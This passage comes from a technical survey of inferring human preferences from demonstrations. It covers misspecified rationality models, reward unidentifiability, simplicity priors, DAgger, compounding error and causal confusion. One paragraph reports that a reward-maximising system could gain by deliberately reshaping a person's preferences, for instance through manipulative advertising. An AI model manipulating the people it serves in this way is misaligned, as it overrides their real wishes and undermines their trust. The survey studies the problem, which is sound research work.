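The Boltzmann-rational model can therefore work fairly well even when its formula for mistakes is quite wrong, as long as the demonstrator's most common action is always the best one. This condition holds for most random error, but not for the driver who misses nine signs in ten or the naive walker at the door of the donut shop, because in both cases the most common action is the mistake.

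None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor. To see why, pick any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path the added terms cancel, apart from $-\Phi(s_0)$ at the start, so no policy gains on another and the demonstrator behaves exactly as before. But the terms cancel only for the right $\gamma$. With a different discount factor $\gamma'$, the path also collects

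$$(\gamma - \gamma')\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (\gamma')^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

If the two discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98, and $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, every visit to that state earns an extra 10 before discounting, which can outweigh everything the demonstrator cared about. Two true rewards that differ only by such terms lead to identical behaviour, so the learner infers the same thing from both. But the two rewards can have different optimal policies under the learner's own discount factor, and then the learner can't be right about both. A wrong model of where actions lead causes similar problems.

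In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the true reward could be anything, then any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. Geometrically, two rewards at that distance point 60 degrees apart.

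Small differences in behaviour can do even more damage. A driver who rolls through 51 of 100 stop signs is almost indistinguishable from one who rolls through 49, but a learner with $\beta = 1$ infers an advantage for rolling of 0.04 from the first driver and −0.04 from the second. Those rewards are exact opposites, so the distance between them is 1. Skalse and Abate proved that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness, again unless something restricts the possible rewards.

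These are worst-case results. A single pair of rewards that the learner confuses is enough to break the guarantee, even if inference works for most others. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might help, as long as the true reward isn't one of them.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic, although they also found a bad case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a demonstrator who differs only slightly from the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This demonstrator departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which they thought unlikely to happen in practice.

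Under two further conditions they proved that the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ predicts the true policy $\pi^*$, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Halving this error halves the bound. One condition is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, sets the constant $c$. Roughly, it requires that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising the parameter further never makes the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates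 this condition.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a short-sighted demonstrator, Hong and colleagues bound the model's error by $2|A|R_{\max}|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|/\big((1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)\big)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is 50. A model that guessed uniformly among the five actions would have an error of at most $\ln 5$, about 1.6.

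The experiments are therefore more informative than the bound. In three small gridworlds, simulated demonstrators were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. Small errors in the model of the demonstrator came with small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad.

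Hong and colleagues collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people and trained a model to imitate the pooled recordings, as a stand-in for the true human policy. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-optimal play therefore inferred the wrong location for the landing pad. The error shrank gradually as the researchers mixed more of the human policy into the assumed one.

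This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The learner had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the pad, and every improved model lay on a straight line between near-optimal play and the correct model. Real models of people are more likely to be wrong in some other direction.

### How the two sets of results fit together

Skalse and Abate measure error differently from Hong and colleagues. For the drivers who roll 51 and 49 times, Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the largest possible, whereas Hong and colleagues' squared difference is $0.08^2$, or 0.0064. The smaller figure is the better guide if the driver barely cares either way, because getting the preference backwards then does little harm. But we can't tell from the record how much the driver cares. If $\beta$ were 0.01 instead of 1, the same 51 rolls would imply an advantage of 4, and mistaking its sign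 would do a hundred times as much harm.

Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data, so no hidden $\Phi$ can be added to it. This removes the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's result on discounting. The assumption is fair when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, but poor for someone's preferences in general, since many rewards could explain the same behaviour. Better models of people should therefore lead to better inferred rewards in narrow tasks with few unknowns, but neither group offers a comparable guarantee for open-ended preferences.

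### Can a learner work out the biases itself?

Designing the learner to assume a particular bias is also risky, because the demonstrator may have a different one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner designed to look for hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

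Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's bias from data. A learner can't distinguish a bias from a reward by behaviour alone, so they assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. They also tried assuming either that the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner, turning a map and a reward into a policy. When some rewards were known, they trained the network on 7,000 policies and their rewards, then froze it and searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000 policies. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies. Without this initial training, the method earned only 2.6% of the possible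 reward, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its opposite.

The tests used random 14 by 14 grids and twelve simulated demonstrators. Six demonstrators were noise-free, including an optimal one, hyperbolic discounters and an overconfident one. The other six were noisy versions of the first six. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

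| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner, no noise assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
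| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either standard model. But a neural network plans only approximately, and on the optimal demonstrator the exact planner did about ten points better than either learned one. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are more favorable to learning. The exact planner did well on noise-free demonstrators but far worse on some of the noisy ones, and its average was below that of both learned planners. All the demonstrators were simulated, though, and real people may well have different biases in different tasks.

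### Demonstrators who are still learning

A demonstrator's mistakes can also change over time. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated demonstrators who improve as they go, and compared learners that accounted for this improvement with learners that assumed a fixed policy.

In a 5 by 5 gridworld, two squares each had a reward from 0 to 4, which gave 25 possible combinations and a 4% chance of guessing the right one. When the demonstrator was still learning but the learner assumed a fixed policy, the learner ended up giving the true combination a probability barely above 4%. The earliest runs were the most misleading, because a beginner who hasn't yet found the rewards wanders, and a learner that assumes competence interprets the wandering as indifference to the rewards. In most cases, the learner inferred the rewards well if it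 allowed for improvement, even when it was wrong about how the demonstrator improved.

With the right model of the demonstrator, a system can learn more from a beginner than from an expert. Suppose one button gives an apple and another gives a banana, but each gives the wrong fruit with probability $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the buttons are equivalent, and someone who knows this reveals nothing by pressing either. A beginner who gets a banana and then switches buttons has revealed a preference for apples. Optimism can also make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

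Giles and Chan think their results support the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording begins. Rehearsal protects a learner that assumes a fixed policy, but it discards the early attempts, which a learner with a better model could have used.

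## Can more observation reveal what the demonstrator really wanted?

More observation can reveal nearly everything about a perfectly rational demonstrator's reward if the learner sees the demonstrator act in different environments. But if the learner doesn't know how rational the demonstrator is, even a record of what the demonstrator would do in every situation fits opposite rewards equally well.

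### A perfectly rational demonstrator

Some differences between rewards never show in behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent whose rewards for four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 lead to the same choices in every environment, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number only changes the scale on which reward is measured. The difference is harmless if a planner simply maximises the inferred reward in a task that never ends, but in a task that stops at a goal, an extra point per step would reward delay. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, so the learner has to assume that the demonstrator cares about something.

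Changing the environment can reveal other differences in what an agent values. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also value a square $y$ a little and pass through it when a shortest path allows. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until someone moves the walls. If the agent then settles at $y$ when $y$ is 4 steps away and $x$ is 11, $y$ must be worth at least $\gamma^7$ times as much as $x$, or about 21% with a discount factor of 0.8.

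A learner that could freely redesign the environment would need few such tests. It would first make the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at once, halving the candidates for the best state in each round. It would find the worst state the same way. In every other state, it would then offer the agent a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent was nearly indifferent. With 100 states, the learner would need about 14 rounds to find the best and worst, and 10 more to estimate every other reward to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

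No real experimenter has that much control, but a single environment can be badly misleading. Amin and Singh simulated 10 by 10 mazes in which the largest reward was 10. For the best method that used only one maze, the error on the worst square still averaged more than 5.

Hidden potentials, the terms $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ from the previous section, are harder to classify. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a demonstrator who follows a version of the Boltzmann rule with a known $\beta$. Pick any number $v(s)$ for each state, and the reward

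$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

explains the policy $\pi$ perfectly. With $\Phi = -v$, the last two terms are the average of the hidden potential. There is one free number per state, and watching the same environment for longer does nothing to fix any of them.

Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding potentials to a reward leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. This holds if the learner records the reward by the state actually reached and keeps the same discount factor, but it can fail if the learner records the reward by the action. Suppose a learner awards a taxi driver 99 points for turning towards a bridge and deducts 100 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two cancel and affect no choice. If roadworks later divert the same turn into a side street, the learner still awards the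 99 points but never deducts the 100, so a planner will keep making a pointless turn.

Watching the driver before and after the diversion could expose the false bonus. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior in two environments, or under two discount factors, is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the two differ enough in how actions affect the future.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

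These results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They called the link between the two a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

A person's behavior can be described as a policy $\pi$, which a planner $p$ produces from a reward $R$. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Suppose the learner is given all of $\pi$, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up, and has to split it into $p$ and $R$. It still can't identify the person's reward from $\pi$ alone, because for any reward, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$.

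Three especially simple ways of splitting the policy reveal nothing about what the person wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. In the stop-sign example, each of the 100 signs counts as a separate state, so the driver rolls through 90 particular signs and stops at the other 10.

| Planner | Reward | What a full optimiser of that reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the driver's record whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere | Anything, since all behaviour is equally good |
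| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver did, 0 otherwise | Repeats the record exactly |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver did, 0 otherwise | Does the opposite at every sign |

They also describe a fourth possibility, which reverses both the planner and the reward in the true explanation. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives $p(R)$, the same policy. For the stop-sign driver, $\beta = 1$ implied that the reward for rolling was 2.20 higher than for stopping. With $\beta = -1$, the same formula implies that the reward for stopping is 2.20 higher, and that the driver tends to choose the action they value less. Both explanations predict 90 rolls in 100, but an optimiser would never stop if it maximised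 the first reward and would always stop if it maximised the second.

A learner that can't rule out any reward can't guarantee good results either. Write $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$, meaning the value lost by following it instead of the best policy for $R$. Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017, for a learner that sees a corrupted reward, that every policy $\pi$ satisfies

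$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that the same bound applies here. Whatever policy the learner chooses, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible. The argument again uses the change of sign. Let $W$ be the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward, and let $R$ be a reward under which it occurs. A policy that gains value under $R$ loses the same amount under $-R$, so its regrets under the two rewards add up to at least $W$, and one of them must be at least $W/2$. At a single stop sign with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin guarantees a regret of at most 1, and no other policy guarantees less.

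This is only a worst-case bound. A learner that accepted the second explanation in the table would copy the driver and so do no worse than the driver.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't help identify what a demonstrator wanted. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them.

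A program that outputs a fitting pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to output the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce each degenerate pair. For the reward in the table's second row, for example, it runs the policy and checks whether the action matches. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity. Reversing the true pair adds little more than two minus signs to its program.

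The true pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to include the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and may change their answers when the order of the questions changes. Armstrong and Mindermann took this to suggest that the policy alone doesn't determine these details. They offered their claim about complexity as a conjecture, since formally defining a reasonable pair would probably solve the original problem.

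The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is written as the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above add at most $c$ bits, for some $c$ that seems intuitively small, but they have no independent definition of "reasonable". Still, this objection doesn't help a learner much, because whoever designed the special language would already have to know the true pair.

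A small $c$ can still matter. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its description. If the two minus signs add 10 bits, the driver with $\beta = 1$ is about 1,000 times as probable as the driver with $\beta = -1$, which might be enough to determine the sign. But if the conjecture is right, the same prior disfavors the true pair. If describing the driver's real biases takes 100 bits more than describing a degenerate pair, the true explanation is less probable by a factor of $2^{100}$.

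Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs, because they can run almost as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't either, since each degenerate pair makes one of them trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could get around this by using one pair in half the states and another in the rest.

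### What other evidence could help?

Varying the environment solved most of the problem for a rational demonstrator, but it doesn't help by itself here. The driver with $\beta = -1$ would tend to choose the worse option in every test. If a demonstrator always chose the worse option, Amin and Singh's procedure would return exactly the opposite of the true reward after the same 24 rounds.

New environments become useful once the learner makes an assumption about the planner. Suppose a town puts flashing lights on its stop signs, and a driver who used to roll through 90 in 100 now stops at 95. If the learner assumes that the lights changed what the driver saw and not what the driver wanted, it can infer that the driver probably always wanted to stop but hadn't noticed the signs. Without that assumption, the same record could come from a driver who likes rolling through stop signs but dislikes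 doing it under flashing lights.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. They concern what counts as rational or which rewards are plausible, and observation alone can't supply them. A simple one is that $\beta$ must be positive, which rules out the driver who prefers the worse option but not the one who misses nine signs in ten. Shah and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they started their network off as an optimal planner.

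A learner can infer more if it makes stronger assumptions about the demonstrator. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues assume that a person plans only part of the way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Their system can then infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it. People also routinely infer one another's goals, and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded from this agreement that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

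Asking the driver does not solve the problem, because the complete policy already includes every answer the driver would give. To use those answers, the learner has to assume that the driver is honest and understands their own motives. This is often reasonable, but it is another assumption about the planner.

Examining the demonstrator's internal decision procedure might reveal more than behaviour can. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win the money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. If her procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want to lose. Either procedure can produce the same call. However, someone still has to know which part of the procedure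 represents winning, which would be much harder to find in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

Observation can mislead if the learner influences the person it observes. A system that shows someone manipulative advertisements may conclude from the purchases that the person likes the products. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system maximising expected reward could have a reason to change the person's preferences deliberately. It could gain by creating a preference that was very easy to satisfy, even if it assigned a low probability to that preference being genuine, as long as satisfying it did little harm under the original preference.

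### Christiano: the model of mistakes is what matters

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, but Christiano considered even this simplified problem far from solved.

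Christiano argued that to do better than a perfect imitator, the learner has to decide which parts of the demonstrator's behaviour are mistakes and discard them. He therefore called the model of errors "the main affair".

Ordinary machine learning doesn't provide such a model, because it rewards accurate predictions. In the stop-sign example, the driver might like rolling, fail to notice signs or have $\beta = -1$. These explanations can all predict rolling with probability 0.9, which gives them the same average loss of about 0.325 per sign, so training for accuracy can't distinguish between them. Christiano also didn't expect describing human imperfections by hand to be any easier than describing all of human behaviour.

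He still thought inferring users' goals was a particularly promising approach to AI safety, partly because researchers could start building and testing such systems straight away. In narrow tasks such as driving between two places, people are close enough to rational for a simple model of errors to work. He doubted that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions have wider consequences.

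This leaves imitation as a fallback, since a learner can copy a person, mistakes included, without knowing which actions were mistakes.

### Catastrophic or merely undesirable?

A learner can get the sign of every reward right and still be dangerous if it gets the sizes wrong. Competent demonstrators avoid both scratching a table and injuring a person, so their demonstrations may contain neither. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) makes the related point that expert demonstrations alone can't show an intention to avoid dangerous situations.

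Random mistakes don't help much either. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ chooses 10,000 times between a safe action worth 0 and a bad action with a penalty of 10. The probability of taking the bad action is about $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000, each time, so the chance that it never appears in the record is 64%. With a penalty of 1,000, it is practically certain never to appear. A record without the bad action therefore favours the larger penalty over the smaller one by a factor of only about 1.6.

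In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) tried to recover the missing information from how careful the demonstrator was. A person steering a robot slows down near people, even if no accident ever happens. Young animals similarly learn to fear a predator by watching a parent's reaction, without having to see an attack.

The environment was a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of it. At each step the demonstrator chose a direction and a level of carefulness $c$. The move went as intended with probability $1 - 2^{-c}$, and the penalty for making it rose in proportion to $c$.

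A simplified version shows why this choice is so informative. Suppose each level of carefulness costs 1 and every slip leads to a loss $L$. Raising carefulness from $c-1$ to $c$ reduces the expected loss by $L\,2^{-c}$, so it is worthwhile only if $L$ is at least $2^c$. Someone who stops at level $c$ therefore reveals that

$$2^c \le L \le 2^{c+1}$$

A person who chooses level 3 stands to lose between 8 and 16, and one who chooses level 13 stands to lose between 8,192 and 16,384. A learner can therefore infer more about the size of the loss from a single careful move than from 10,000 uneventful ones.

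For comparison, Hanslope and Aitchison tested a maximum-entropy method without carefulness on 10,000 simulated runs. It found the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. Their own method, with 14 levels of carefulness, captured how severe the penalty was from 100 simulated runs. It also did so from 10 runs by one of the researchers, who held down the arrow keys longer to move more carefully. The rewards inferred from those 10 runs varied considerably, however.

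The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different algorithms, and because moves never went astray in the environment without carefulness. The researcher also knew the game well and entered the level of carefulness directly, whereas a robot would have to estimate it from something like a person's speed. Reading carefulness as a measure of danger requires its own assumption about the planner, since an anxious person may be slow around harmless objects and a reckless person may be fast around dangerous ones.

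### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can keep every reward that is compatible with the demonstrations instead of choosing one. Researchers call these rewards the feasible reward set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds the set from several imperfect demonstrators. Someone declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible return, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit.

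Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues proved that the set can shrink to nearly the right rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. For this to happen, the data must include, for every badly wrong reward, a demonstrator whose limit excludes it. The demonstrators must therefore cover enough different situations, and their limits must be fairly tight.

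One test used a 20 by 20 gridworld with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew about only one portal, so all of them performed poorly, but together they knew every shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's average shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treated the demonstrators' common detours as signs of what they wanted.

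A test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave a similar but weaker result. Five simulated demonstrators could each use one of five arithmetic tools correctly but made mistakes with the others. The scores learned from all five ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from a constant reward.

The feasible set still contains uninformative rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that most widely separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad. The declared limits are a larger problem, because they provide information about rationality that can't be inferred from behaviour.

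Suppose the rewards for rolling and stopping can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the true rewards are 1 for stopping and 0 for rolling. The driver who rolls through 90 signs in 100 falls short of the best possible average reward by 0.9. Declaring a limit of 0.1 on this shortfall would wrongly exclude the true rewards, while a limit of 0.9 would exclude nothing. Observing a second driver who stops at 99 signs in 100, with a limit of 0.05, would exclude every reward that favours rolling by more than about 0.05. But this works only if someone already knows the second driver is better. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking the system's performance, which again requires some way to recognise good performance.

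## How can a learner fail in ways its demonstrators never did?

A clone can predict its demonstrator almost perfectly and still fail when it acts alone, because its own actions affect which situations it encounters next. A driver who always stays in the middle of the lane never demonstrates how to steer back from the edge of the road. If the clone makes a small steering error, it reaches a position slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers call this compounding error. It is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations encountered in training and those encountered in use.

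### How small mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of these mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the clone departs from the demonstrator's choice with average probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the demonstrator meets. Then the total cost $J$ of the clone's policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

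$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound on the added cost is 10. On the demonstrator's path the clone makes $T\epsilon = 0.1$ mistakes per run on average, and one mistake can spoil up to 100 steps. If each mistake cost only one step, and the error rate stayed at 0.001 wherever the clone went, the added cost would be 0.1.

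A clone that makes all its mistakes on the first step can reach the full expected loss of 10 steps, because it goes wrong there in one run in ten and then loses all 100 steps. If the mistakes are spread evenly across the run and the clone never recovers, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps. A car that drifts a little and then straightens up loses far less, so the actual loss depends heavily on how easily the clone can recover from a mistake.

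### DAgger: correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing demonstrations. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works like this:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's own runs.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
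3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

After enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations collected over all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, is $u$. If a driver can always recover with at most 2 added to the total, an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps adds at most 0.2 plus the $O(1)$ term. If one wrong action can send the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

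The guarantee also assumes that some available policy can do well on all the collected situations, and that the training method continues to perform well as the dataset grows. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. Above all, DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training and can give the right action for situations the learner got into. This is a lot of work, which is one reason to build imitators that query the demonstrator only when their uncertainty is high.

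Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. An ordinary clone didn't improve with more laps from a human player, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary clone often got stuck against an obstacle. Its demonstrator, a near-optimal planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so it never showed how to get past an obstacle at close range. A company that trains on well-handled driving, as Tesla did, risks the same gap in its training data unless its clips include recoveries.

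### Is cloning really that bad?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that ordinary cloning can do much better than Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound suggests. That bound starts from the error rate per step, while the 2024 paper used the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator at some point in a run.

Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the first departure, the clone and the demonstrator are on the same path, so the probability of a departure is the same whichever of them is acting. If a run can earn at most $R$ in total, the clone loses at most $R$ times that probability. Training with the logarithmic loss, the one usually used for cloning, reduces the probability in proportion to the number of demonstrations $n$, however long the runs are. With $J$ now standing for total reward,

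$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. If each step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals the length of the task and the loss grows linearly. A task twice as long then needs twice as many demonstrations for the same total loss, where the older analysis required four times as many.

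The worked case above still holds, since a clone known only to err once in 1,000 steps can still lose 10. The result concerns how quickly departures become rare as demonstrations are added, and it has conditions. The learner must use essentially the same rule at every step, as neural networks usually do, and one of its possible policies must match the demonstrator exactly. If none does, the loss can again grow quadratically for some forms of cloning, and more data won't prevent it.

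The linear result also doesn't cover demonstrators who vary their choices, like the stop-sign driver. For them, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length, and Foster and colleagues proved that DAgger-style corrections can't prevent this in general. Corrections can still help when the demonstrator is hard to imitate exactly but mistakes are easy to fix.

The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Longer runs didn't noticeably increase the clone's normalised loss on a simulated walking task or an Atari game. They did increase it on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings required a more complex policy. All the demonstrators were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so the condition about matching held by design, but it may not hold with human demonstrators.

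### Causal confusion: when more information makes a clone worse

A clone can also fail because it relies on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that can see the light may learn to brake only when the light is on.

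Such a clone can score very well on recordings of the driver. Suppose the driver brakes once in every 1,000 video frames, for 20 frames in a row, and the light follows one frame behind the brake. A clone that brakes exactly when the light is on matches the driver in 998 frames and is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards. On the road it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car starts braking. Testing the clone on more recordings of the driver wouldn't reveal the fault, since the light and the brake go together there too.

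de Haan and colleagues tested this in two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In one version, the clone could see the previous action. In the Atari games this was a small number in the corner of the screen. In the other version, the researchers replaced that information with random noise or left the original image alone. Both clones had the same architecture and the same demonstrations, and both predicted the demonstrator almost perfectly on held-out data. The clone that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, it predicted better and played worse.

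The same pattern appeared in driving results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had obtained in the game Grand Theft Auto V, where they compared a clone that saw the car's recent path with one that didn't.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
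| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The ranges for interventions and collisions overlap, so those rows are weaker evidence than the averages suggest. Still, the clone with more information drove only about half as far, even though it predicted better.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy that treats each input as a possible cause and runs experiments. They first trained a single network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it could act on any subset. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, too many to try one by one, so the algorithm tried a few, scored them, and estimated how much each input helped or hurt. It scored them either by the total reward of a run or by asking the demonstrator about the situations where the candidate policies disagreed most.

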